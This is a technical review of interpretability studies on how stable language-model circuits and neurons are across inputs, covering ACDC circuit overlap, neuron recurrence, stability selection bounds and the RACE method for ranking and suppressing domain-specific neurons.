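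They selected the circuits with ACDC, which patches one connection at a time and removes it if the output hardly changes. ACDC measures patching effects directly instead of estimating them from gradients, but each removal can change the effects of the remaining connections. If two connections are interchangeable, ACDC can remove either one, which makes the other necessary.

| Model | Index, same band | Index, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
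|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band, so most of the disagreement appears even within a single band. The lower overlap in larger models doesn't necessarily mean their circuits are less stable, because ACDC also kept a much smaller share of their connections, 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B compared with 30.9% in Pythia-70M. The index expected by chance is therefore about 0.01 for the largest model and 0.18 for the smallest. Relative to chance, overlap is higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

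The last column shows whether the structural differences matter. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one condition. The added connections also improved accuracy on the other bands, where the average gain was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band they came from. If connections found only for rare words, for example, did something specific to those words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. The small advantage on the original band disappeared under zero ablation, though the larger models then performed so poorly that there was little accuracy to compare.

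In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

### A majority works better than unanimity

In these experiments, the connections shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Lowering the consensus threshold to at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference between that core and the full circuit. The same was true of every model above 70 million parameters.

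Redundancy can explain why requiring unanimity fails. Suppose that two routes through the network do the same job, and that each run of ACDC keeps one of them at random. After five runs, one route must have appeared at least three times, so a majority rule always keeps one. A unanimous rule keeps a route only if all five runs chose the same one, which happens one time in 16. If several steps of the computation each have two routes, the circuit kept by the unanimous rule will almost certainly lack something essential. A very high consensus threshold for neurons could similarly discard a whole group of interchangeable neurons when the network needs at least one of them.

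When circuits were found separately on three samples from the same band in Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on another sample from their band as on the sample used to find them. A single run is therefore not enough to distinguish a necessary connection from one selected by chance over an equally good alternative.

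The accuracy figures depend on keeping connections rather than components. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of any component in the strict core, the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. Selecting a neuron normally keeps all its outgoing connections, so a strict core of neurons might lose less accuracy than a strict core of connections. But a component in this experiment is an entire head or MLP block, and keeping all its connections restores a large part of the model.

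### A test with two known mechanisms

To check that their transfer test could detect differences between circuits, Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers, each of which had to follow one of two rules depending on the first token of the prompt. The model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore everything between the first token and the final query and give an answer memorised in training.

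Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP blocks. The researchers then applied the same procedure to these six. The index averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from the circuits' sizes. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish mechanisms that differ this much, though two mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be much harder to separate.

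A smaller experiment on verb agreement supported the main result. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit carried over to other bands, and the majority core had about the same accuracy as the full circuits. Rarer words did not consistently produce larger circuits here, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

All of this evidence comes from one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. For the copying task, the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about one to three percentage points. ACDC also made a single decision for each connection across all positions in the text, so it could have missed circuits that use the same connection at different positions. Makou and colleagues did not look inside components, so their results don't show whether rare and common words use different neurons within the same MLP block.

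### Reading a low overlap

In Pythia-1.4B, the index between frequency bands was 0.37 and the added connections transferred almost completely. In the two-rule models, the index was 0.21 and there was no transfer. The difference between these indices is too small, and depends too much on circuit size, to distinguish the two cases. A low index shows that the selection does not identify a unique set of units, but concluding that the model computes the answer differently also requires evidence that the circuits fail on each other's inputs.

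High overlap between circuits can also mislead, because the same component may use different information on different inputs. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found an attention head that copies the correct name in IOI whether that name comes first or second. The head relies on a signal marking the second item of a pair when the correct name comes second, but receives more general signals about sentence structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and they are only suggestive, but comparing circuits only by their components would miss the difference.

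Wu and colleagues' claim about templates could still hold despite Makou and colleagues' results, since word frequency may matter less than sentence structure. Testing the claim would require running each template's circuit on every other template and comparing the losses with those between samples of the same template. Until then, it is safest to select units for an edit using several templates and to test the edit on templates not used for selection.

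## Which neurons recur across a thousand examples of a task

The circuit studies above mostly scored connections between components (whole attention heads and MLP blocks), so they don't show how much the important neurons change from one input to the next. Li and Subramani measured this by recording the highest-scoring neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then counting how many of those neurons were also among the highest-scoring on other examples. They did the same for components.

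### One circuit per example

They studied five models: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3. The six tasks were

- Addition of two-digit numbers
- Boolean Logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- IOI, the task of naming the person who receives an object
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions

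Each example had a corrupted partner with a different answer. For each example, Li and Subramani scored every unit by its effect on the log-probability of the correct answer, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. The top K% of units form that example's circuit, Cᵢ, with K = 10% in the main results.

The task circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the 1,000 example circuits, so P is a consensus threshold. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

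Reuse = average over all examples i of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. With P = 50%, the task circuit is {a, b}. It covers two of the four units in each of the first two circuits and one of the four in the third, so Reuse is 42%.

### Components recur and most neurons do not

With K = 10% and P = 50%, the median Reuse for components was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons. Reuse fell for both components and neurons as P rose. Under EAP-IG, components still had an average Reuse of 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example. Neuron Reuse fell below 2% at P = 75% and to almost zero at P = 85%.

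Some of the recurrence of components would occur by chance. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% has room for 24 units. EAP-IG nearly always scores MLP blocks above heads, so on Addition blocks filled an average of 23.7 of the 24 places. If the method filled all 24 places with blocks chosen at random, each block would appear in 92% of the circuits, and Reuse at P = 50% would be 100%. The heads of Llama 3.2 3B are better evidence that components recur more often than chance predicts. On Addition, each example's circuit had room for about 42 of the model's 672 heads, and 29 heads appeared in at least half of the circuits, whereas none would have if heads were chosen at random.

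The 3.9% for neurons comes to roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, because each example's circuit contains 10% of all neurons, or about 23,000 in Llama, 24,000 in Gemma and 35,000 in Qwen3. If neurons were selected at random, each would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and essentially none would reach 500.

Judging by the published sizes of the task circuits, the reported percentages seem to be the size of the task circuit divided by the size of an example's circuit, which is simpler than the formula for Reuse. Over the 30 combinations of model and task, this ratio has a median of 3.9% for EAP-IG and 4.5% for RelP, the same as the reported figures. The ratio equals Reuse only if every neuron in the task circuit appears in every example. Most of the recurring neurons appear in between 50% and 75% of examples, so the formula would give roughly 2% to 3%.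 If so, 900 to 1,400 is the typical size of the whole task circuit and any one example uses somewhat more than half of it, but the contrast with components remains.

### The few recurring neurons matter

To test whether the task circuit affects the answers, Li and Subramani set all its units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared this with zeroing a control set of the same size, drawn at random from outside the task circuit:

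necessity = (accuracy without control set − accuracy without task circuit) / original accuracy

A necessity of 0.5 means that removing the task circuit costs half of the original accuracy more than removing random units does.

They also measured the specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss on that task when the other five tasks' circuits are each removed instead. The table gives the results for K = 10% and P = 50%. Reuse is a median, and the other two columns are averages.

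| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Setting about 1% or less of a model's neurons to zero typically halves its accuracy, and the damage falls mainly on the task the neurons came from. The pattern held when Li and Subramani fixed the neurons at their averages instead, with gaps of 36.1 and 30.7 points.

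The necessity of components under EAP-IG is hard to interpret. The control set should contain as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the task circuit, but Llama's circuit for Addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Neurons don't have this problem because there are hundreds of thousands to choose from. Random neurons are still a weak control, because many are barely active and removing them does little. The circuits of other tasks are a stronger control because they also consist of high-scoring neurons.

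The recurring neurons are only partly specific to their task. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the accuracy on Addition and 55% to 72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Editing one task's recurring neurons would therefore considerably reduce accuracy on other tasks.

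The loss of accuracy also doesn't show what the neurons contribute. The ARC Challenge circuit of Gemma 2 2B has only 173 neurons, yet removing them lowered accuracy from 57% to between 16% and 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. The neurons may help the model find the right answer, or they may only make it reply with a letter, since the test counts any other reply as wrong.

Li and Subramani attribute specificity to low overlap between the neuron circuits of different tasks, which have a Jaccard index near zero except for the two ARC tasks. Some of these indices have to be low because the circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has 6,874 neurons, so even if it contained all 173 neurons of the ARC Challenge circuit, the index would be only 0.03. The published sizes imply that the four tasks other than ARC Easy share an average of about 35 of those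 173 neurons, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Some of the shared neurons may be for answering multiple-choice questions, a format that CopyColors and ARC both use.

### Recurring neurons that only track the template

IOI is the clearest case of neurons recurring without being important. Its neurons recurred more than those of most tasks, but removing its task circuit left accuracy unchanged. An extra experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used the features of sparse autoencoders in place of neurons. These autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which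 divides its probability by at least 160,000.

Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary between examples. The filter for knowledge neurons had the same weakness, as the grammar neurons showed.

Features were otherwise much like neurons. Their average Reuse in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from Addition. The specificity gaps were nearly the same. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, largely because of how Li and Subramani defined them. For each example, they took the top 10% of features with a non-zero score (1,000 to 3,000 features), but the top 10% of all neurons (24,000).

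### Why components recur without being specific

The same components appear in the circuits of very different tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits for pairs of tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and in Gemma 2 the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

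Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the targeted one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

An MLP block in these models contains between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons, so a block can recur even if no neuron in it does. If each example relied on a random 10% of the neurons, every block would contain hundreds of important neurons on every example, so block reuse would be high even with zero neuron reuse. Removing a block would also damage every task, because it would remove neurons that each task relies on. High recurrence and low specificity can therefore both result from analysing large units, without any shared algorithm. Li and Subramani also allow for a more favourable explanation, that models learn general-purpose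 operations and apply them to many tasks.

Raising P, the minimum share of examples in which a neuron must appear, from 50% to 85% reduced average necessity from about 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.19, because so few neurons remained. Larger circuits were less specific. When each example's circuit contained the top 30% of neurons, the specificity gap under EAP-IG dropped from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

### Disagreement between methods, and a decline during training

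Neurons recur much less than components under both EAP-IG and RelP, but the two methods select different units. For the same model and task, their task circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.16 share 28% of their members. For components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

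Both sets of neurons nevertheless had a necessity of about 0.5. Either the shared neurons account for most of each set's necessity, or the model has many neurons whose removal would do similar damage. Removing only the shared neurons would help decide between these explanations. Until then, a neuron's absence from one method's task circuit is poor evidence that the neuron is unnecessary for the task.

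Li and Subramani also tracked recurrence through the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released intermediate versions. They measured only components, using 500 examples per task and a consensus threshold of 95%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed below 27% on every task for the rest of the main training run.

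This should not be read as a mechanism breaking down, because the early circuits recurred when the model could not do these tasks. It was still close to guessing on Addition, CopyColors and ARC for most of that run, and an undertrained network may treat all inputs alike. In a last phase of training on selected data, accuracy on CopyColors rose from 38% to 98%, and Reuse rose to between 30% and 33%. On IOI, Reuse fell to 7% in the same phase. It is unknown whether recurrence among neurons follows a similar course.

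### Two hundred neurons that reproduce verb agreement

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce how the model matches verbs to subjects, including on sentences not used to find those neurons. This looks hard to reconcile with a Reuse of 3.9%. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron again for each token position at which it matters.

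They used four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each template they took 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural. They averaged each neuron's RelP score over the pairs and kept the neurons with the highest averages. On 40 new pairs, they then fixed all other neurons at their average activations and measured the margin m between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms:

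faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with no neurons intact) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons intact)

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full margin. The reverse test fixes the circuit's neurons at their average values and leaves the rest intact, which should give 0. With about 200 neurons in the circuit, both results were close to ideal.

The difference in scale between the two studies explains part of the contrast. The top 10% of neurons in this model would be about 46,000 neurons. If the 200 appeared in every example's circuit and nothing else recurred, Reuse would be 0.4%, even if those 200 completely controlled the behaviour. Reuse counts each neuron once regardless of its score, so the result depends mostly on the thousands of weak neurons near the bottom of the list. Their scores are so close together that small variations between inputs can move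 them across the cut-off. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons' average scores are widely spread, with pronounced outliers, so a short list can account for most of the effect.

The sentence pairs were also much more uniform. Each pair switches a noun at a fixed position between singular and plural, so the same few neurons can respond to the change every time. A neuron that detects plurals gets a positive score whichever form the original sentence uses, so averaging does not cancel it. But in Li and Subramani's Addition task, the corrupted input is another sum chosen at random, so the digits that differ vary from pair to pair. The ARC questions cover all of school science. Arora and colleagues tested each circuit only on new sentences from its own template. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for different templates had almost no overlap, which suggests that one set of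 200 neurons may not work for all of them.

The faithfulness test is also easier to pass than it may seem, because it fixes the other neurons at their averages over similar sentences. Those averages preserve whatever the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The attention blocks run normally throughout the test.

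Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron whose effect recurs across a more varied dataset. They asked a chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each scored at least 0.5% of the total that the researchers were explaining. One of these neurons, in layer 23, seemed to push the model towards naming a capital. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on all 50 questions, and in most cases could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

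### The top 1% of neurons

If weak neurons near the cut-off were the main reason for low recurrence, a shorter list should recur much more. Task circuit sizes provide a check, because dividing a task circuit's size by the size of an example's circuit gives the upper limit on Reuse. At P = 50%, the true value is at least half of that limit. The table shows the range of task circuit sizes across the five models under EAP-IG, with the upper limit on Reuse in brackets.

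| Task | Recurring neurons within the top 1% | Recurring neurons within the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 20–47 (0.9–1.7%) | 160–276 (0.7–0.9%) |
| ARC Easy | 40–73 (1.7–3.0%) | 284–475 (1.2–2.0%) |
| IOI | 130–254 (4–11%) | 1,104–2,180 (3–10%) |
| Boolean Logic | 115–424 (5–14%) | 764–2,862 (3–12%) |
| Addition | 304–406 (10–17%) | 851–1,334 (4–5%) |
| CopyColors | 330–763 (9–32%) | 4,695–6,874 (13–30%) |

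For the median combination of model and task, at most about 9% of the top 1% of neurons recur in at least half of the examples, more than twice the figure for the top 10%. Addition accounts for much of the increase because its share roughly triples, so many of its non-recurring neurons must have been weak ones. For the ARC tasks, the share hardly rises above 1% to 3%, which suggests that even the strongest neurons differ from one science question to another.

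The top 1% is still a list of 2,300 to 3,500 neurons, at least ten times as long as the one for verb agreement. The 200 strongest neurons on each example might recur more, but Li and Subramani did not test shorter lists. Another possibility is that many neurons with high averages are important on only a minority of inputs, so counting appearances excludes them even though averaging keeps them.

### Selecting from half the data at a time

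Statisticians had long before faced a similar problem, that of choosing a few relevant variables out of thousands when the choice changes with the data. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed running the selection many times, each on a random half of the observations, and keeping the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the runs. They suggest about 100 runs and a π between 0.6 and 0.9.

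They illustrated the method on data linking the activity of 4,088 genes in a bacterium to its production of vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the 115 samples, so that only those six could be related to the vitamin. The Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 14 of the shuffled genes when they tuned it in the usual way. When they instead ran the selection repeatedly on half the samples at a time, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six unshuffled ones.

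The method comes with a bound on the number of mistakes. If there are p variables and the procedure selects q of them from a half-sample on average, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)·p)

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) has the version of the reasoning that is easiest to follow. It repeatedly splits the data into two halves and selects variables from each. An irrelevant variable is selected from one half with probability at most q/p. Because the halves share no observations, it is selected from both with probability at most (q/p)². A variable selected from a fraction π of all the halves must have been selected from both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the splits, which is 80% for π = 0.9. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a value t with probability at most m/t, so an irrelevant variable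 passes the threshold with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

Li and Subramani's main results use a threshold of π = 50%, where the denominator is zero and the bound is undefined. A variable selected from exactly one half of every split reaches a frequency of 50% without ever being selected from both halves.

The bound also depends heavily on how many units each run selects. For the 229,376 neurons of Llama 3.2 3B and a threshold of 0.9, it allows

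- 2,867 false selections if each run selects 10% of the neurons
- 29 if each run selects 1%
- 0.2 if each run selects 200 neurons

Selecting the top 10% would therefore make the bound useless. For the bound to guarantee at most one expected false selection, each run could select no more than about 430 neurons.

### The assumptions behind the bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, and that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be selected by mistake. The selection on each half must also use only that half's data, including to tune any settings. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) states this requirement for its own bound.

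Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, call these assumptions unachievable in practice and single out equal error probability as the strongest. If the procedure tends to make the same mistake on every half-sample, repeating it will confirm the mistake. Like Meinshausen and Bühlmann, they nonetheless report that the bound held up well in experiments with the Lasso.

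Neurons are unlikely to meet this condition. Some have much larger activations than others, and a gradient-based method may overrate the same ones every time. It is also unclear which neurons would count as irrelevant, because nearly every neuron in a network has some small effect. Shah and Samworth avoid both problems by not dividing variables into relevant and irrelevant. For thresholds above one half, their bound limits the number of passing variables that the procedure would rarely select from a half-sample. Suppose each run selects 50 of 1,000 variables and the threshold is 0.6. Then, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability pass the threshold as are selected in a single run. The bound requires no assumption about the quality of the procedure, but it does not protect against a scoring method that is consistently wrong.

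### Half-samples and single inputs

Li and Subramani's consensus threshold resembles π, but it applies to selections from single examples rather than half-samples, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose the neuron with the highest average effect has scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, while all other neurons have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. On a single input, a neuron needs a score of about 1.28 to be in the top 10%. This neuron reaches that score on only 22% of inputs, so a consensus threshold of 50% would reject it. Averaging over a half-sample of 500 inputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.045 and the cut-off to 0.06, so the neuron is selected from practically every half-sample.

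*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) derives bounds for subsamples smaller than half the data, but the guarantee then applies to selection from subsamples of that smaller size. If each subsample were a single input, such a bound would at best confirm that the neurons kept are often selected on single inputs. With 1,000 examples, that is already in little doubt, since the standard error of a frequency near 50% is 1.6 percentage points. The bound would not cover false selections among neurons chosen for their average effect.

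For single inputs, a measure of overlap corrected for chance would be more useful. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, apply one to repeated selections. When every selection has the same size and there are many of them, it comes down to

stability = (o − q/p) / (1 − q/p)

where o is the average share of one selection's members that also appear in another. It is 1 for identical selections and around 0 for random ones, and by a common rule of thumb, values below 0.4 are poor and values above 0.75 excellent. Unlike Reuse, it registers neurons that recur on fewer than half of the inputs. If every example drew its top 10% at random from the same third of the network, each of those neurons would appear in 30% of the circuits. Reuse at P = 50% would be zero, but two examples would share 30% of their neurons, and the stability would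 be 0.22.

None of these procedures tests whether a neuron is specific to the task. A neuron that supports every task the model performs will be selected from almost every half-sample of any one task's examples, and it will count as a correct selection under the bound.

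## Ranking neurons by a cautious estimate of their average contribution

*RACE* (Residual Alignment for Consistency Estimation; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's scores in a language model over a whole domain. It then ranks neurons by a value that the true mean probably exceeds, rather than by how often they reach the top of the list. The method needs only forward runs and no gradients.

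### Each neuron's share of its block's output

An MLP block adds a vector Δr to the residual stream. Each neuron j has a fixed output vector wⱼ, which is one column of the down projection, and multiplies it by its activation aⱼ. The block's output is exactly the sum of these products:

Δr = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

RACE divides Δr by its length to get the direction d, then measures how far each neuron's part extends in that direction:

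eⱼ = aⱼ · (wⱼ · d)

Suppose three neurons write (3, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 0). The sum is (3, 0), so d points along the first axis and the scores are 3, 1 and −1. The scores always add up to the length of the block's output, which is 3 here. A neuron with a negative score reduces that length. The parts at right angles to d (2 and −2 here) cancel out and do not affect the scores.

Wang and colleagues also apply this to attention blocks, where they call each entry of the heads' combined output a "neuron". The results below are for MLP neurons unless stated otherwise.

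### From many observations to a lower bound

Each observation is one token position. On programming and mathematics problems, the model writes its own answers, and each token it generates is an observation. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 produced 98,560 observations on the 378 Python problems in the MBPP+ benchmark and 705,426 on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

RACE treats a neuron's n scores as draws from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are unknown, and combines them with a weak prior assumption about both. Let ē be the average score and SS the sum of squared deviations from it. With the default prior, which is centred on zero and has the weight of one observation, the calculation is

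m = n·ē / (n + 1)

β = 1 + SS/2 + n·ē² / (2(n + 1))

s² = β / ((1 + n/2)(n + 1))

lower bound = m − t·s

Here m is the estimated mean, pulled slightly towards zero, and s is the uncertainty about it. The factor t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n + 2 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for large n. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies above the bound. Neurons with a negative bound score zero.

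The table compares two neurons. Neuron A has 100 observations, an SS of 0.99, a β of 1.62 and an s of 0.018, so its bound is 0.495 − 1.66 · 0.018, or about 0.47.

| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound, 100 observations | Bound, 10,000 observations | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 5 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.3 |

A ranks first with 100 observations and B with 10,000. The neurons are the same in both cases, but the order changes at just under 1,000 observations, when there is enough data to be confident that B's mean is higher. A ranks first by the ratio in the last column regardless of the amount of data.

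### The penalty almost disappears at full sample size

Wang and colleagues want neurons with a large positive mean and a small variance, and they want to exclude any that respond strongly to a handful of observations and are silent on the rest. The lower bound does not really enforce this. For large n it is close to

ē − 1.65 · (standard deviation) / √n

The cautious estimate subtracts about 0.5% of a standard deviation from the mean when all of MBPP+ is used, and about 0.2% with MATH-500. A neuron that scores 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on all others has a mean of 0.001, which the penalty on MBPP+ lowers by only about 17%. It would still rank above a neuron that scores 0.0008 on every token.

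Penalising variation itself requires subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as Chen and colleagues' consistency-aware score (0.7μ − 0.3σ) does. That score is 0.32 for A and −0.18 for B at any sample size.

The penalty also understates the uncertainty, because RACE treats tokens as independent even though the tokens of one program have a lot in common. If each answer counted as only one independent observation, n would be 378 and the penalty would be 16 times as large. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which studies what models learn from training data, warns that a test can overstate the evidence when examples share topics, templates or sources. It estimates each effect on two halves of the data and ranks by the smaller of the two absolute values. The same method could work for neurons, as long as all tokens of an answer go into the same half.

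Dividing the mean by the standard deviation ranks neurons exactly as a t-test for a positive mean would, because every neuron has the same number of observations. Henderson and Newton (2013) explain in *Making the cut* that ranking by such tests fills the top of the list with units that have little measurement error, whether or not their effects are large. Ranking by the plain estimate has the opposite bias, toward units with a lot of measurement error. In the 2013–14 NBA season, for example, 13 of 461 basketball players made every free throw, but their median number of attempts was four. A lower bound is a compromise between the two rankings, and it matters most when data are scarce.

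### Removing neurons that also rank highly on ordinary text

The highest-ranked neurons for code include many that the model needs for any text. When Wang and colleagues set the activations of ten or more of them per layer to zero, all of the model's output deteriorated severely. They therefore also score neurons on a reference corpus in the same way, usually the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2. In each layer, they go down the target ranking, skipping every neuron near the top of the reference ranking, until they have enough. They treat layers separately because scores tend to be higher in later layers.

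The filter makes a large difference. Without it, suppressing five MLP neurons per layer, selected on MBPP+, raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on WikiText-2. With it, suppressing 1% of each layer (about 97 neurons) raised perplexity by 77% on MBPP+ and 3% on WikiText-2. The 3% figure is partly circular because the filter had removed the neurons that scored highly on WikiText-2. Perplexity on MATH-500, a fairer control, rose by 24%. Replacing WikiText-2 with a broad sample of web text changed accuracy on six benchmarks by at most three percentage points, so the choice of reference text seems to matter little.

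In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had earlier used this kind of filter on individual weights. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of the activation it multiplies, then excluded weights that also scored highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge. Deleting weights chosen without this filter destroyed the model's mathematical ability and everything else. When the filter was applied, deletion still destroyed mathematical ability but harmed other tasks only about as much as deleting random weights did.

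Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, is more sceptical of filtering out generally important neurons. He selected 1% of the neurons in a small reasoning model, either by their importance for reasoning or by that importance minus their importance for other text. Ablating the first set increased the model's loss on its reasoning by 0.70, and ablating the second increased it by 0.42. Ablating random neurons had almost no effect. Mishra concludes that the neurons most important for reasoning are largely the generally important ones. This is a good reason not to filter when pruning, because the aim is to keep whatever reasoning needs. It is a weaker reason not to filter before an edit, where some loss of effect on the target may be acceptable if other abilities survive.

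### Suppressing the selected neurons

In the main test, Wang and colleagues suppressed the top 1% of filtered MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, about 3,500 in total. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ test Python programming, MATH-500 and AMC test competition mathematics, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge. They selected neurons on MBPP+ or MATH-500 and used HumanEval+ and AMC to check whether the effect carries over to new problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

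| Selected for | Ranked by | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux | Specificity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 81.4 | |
| Code | RACE | 3.2 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 75.1 | 82.4 | 2.65 |
| Code | Plain mean | 5.8 | 2.4 | 86.4 | 63.4 | 82.3 | 2.26 |
| Code | Mean ÷ standard deviation | 83.3 | 84.8 | 93.8 | 69.4 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Code | Gradient × activation | 23.8 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 46.3 | 78.5 | 1.29 |
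| Code | AttnLRP | 0.0 | 3.1 | 61.4 | 35.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 |
| Mathematics | RACE | 70.2 | 67.5 | 29.0 | 11.9 | 77.8 | 1.76 |
| Mathematics | Plain mean | 61.6 | 55.5 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 77.7 | 1.36 |
| Mathematics | Mean ÷ standard deviation | 74.1 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Gradient × activation | 69.0 | 51.4 | 30.8 | 9.7 | 77.2 | 1.46 |
| Mathematics | AttnLRP | 53.7 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 79.2 | 0.78 |

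The specificity index is the natural logarithm of the average relative drop on the target benchmarks divided by the average relative drop on the others (plus 0.01). Negative values are set to zero. It also includes GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

RACE's code neurons are fairly specific. Suppressing them nearly eliminates programming ability and lowers mathematics accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but leaves general knowledge intact. The mathematics neurons are less specific, since suppressing them lowers programming scores by 12 to 16 points.

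The ratio of mean to standard deviation performs worst, although it is the only ranking in the table that requires steady contributions. Suppressing the same number of neurons chosen by this ratio left performance on the target domain unchanged. Wang and colleagues explain that the ratio overrates neurons with weak but steady contributions, as activation precision did in the image classifier. RACE's success therefore seems to come from selecting neurons with large average contributions rather than low variance.

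### Whether the lower bound improves on the plain mean

RACE has a higher index than the plain mean in both domains, but the reason is unclear. With 98,560 or 705,426 observations, the penalty is tiny, so the two rankings should select mostly the same neurons. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the selections overlap.

For code, RACE's whole advantage over the plain mean comes from AMC, which has only 134 problems. If the plain mean had scored 75.1 there instead of 63.4, its index would have been 2.67, slightly above RACE's. Accuracy on the smaller benchmarks also seems to fluctuate a good deal. On GPQA, it rose from 45.5% to 52.5% when RACE's code neurons were turned off, and there is no obvious reason why that should make a model better at science.

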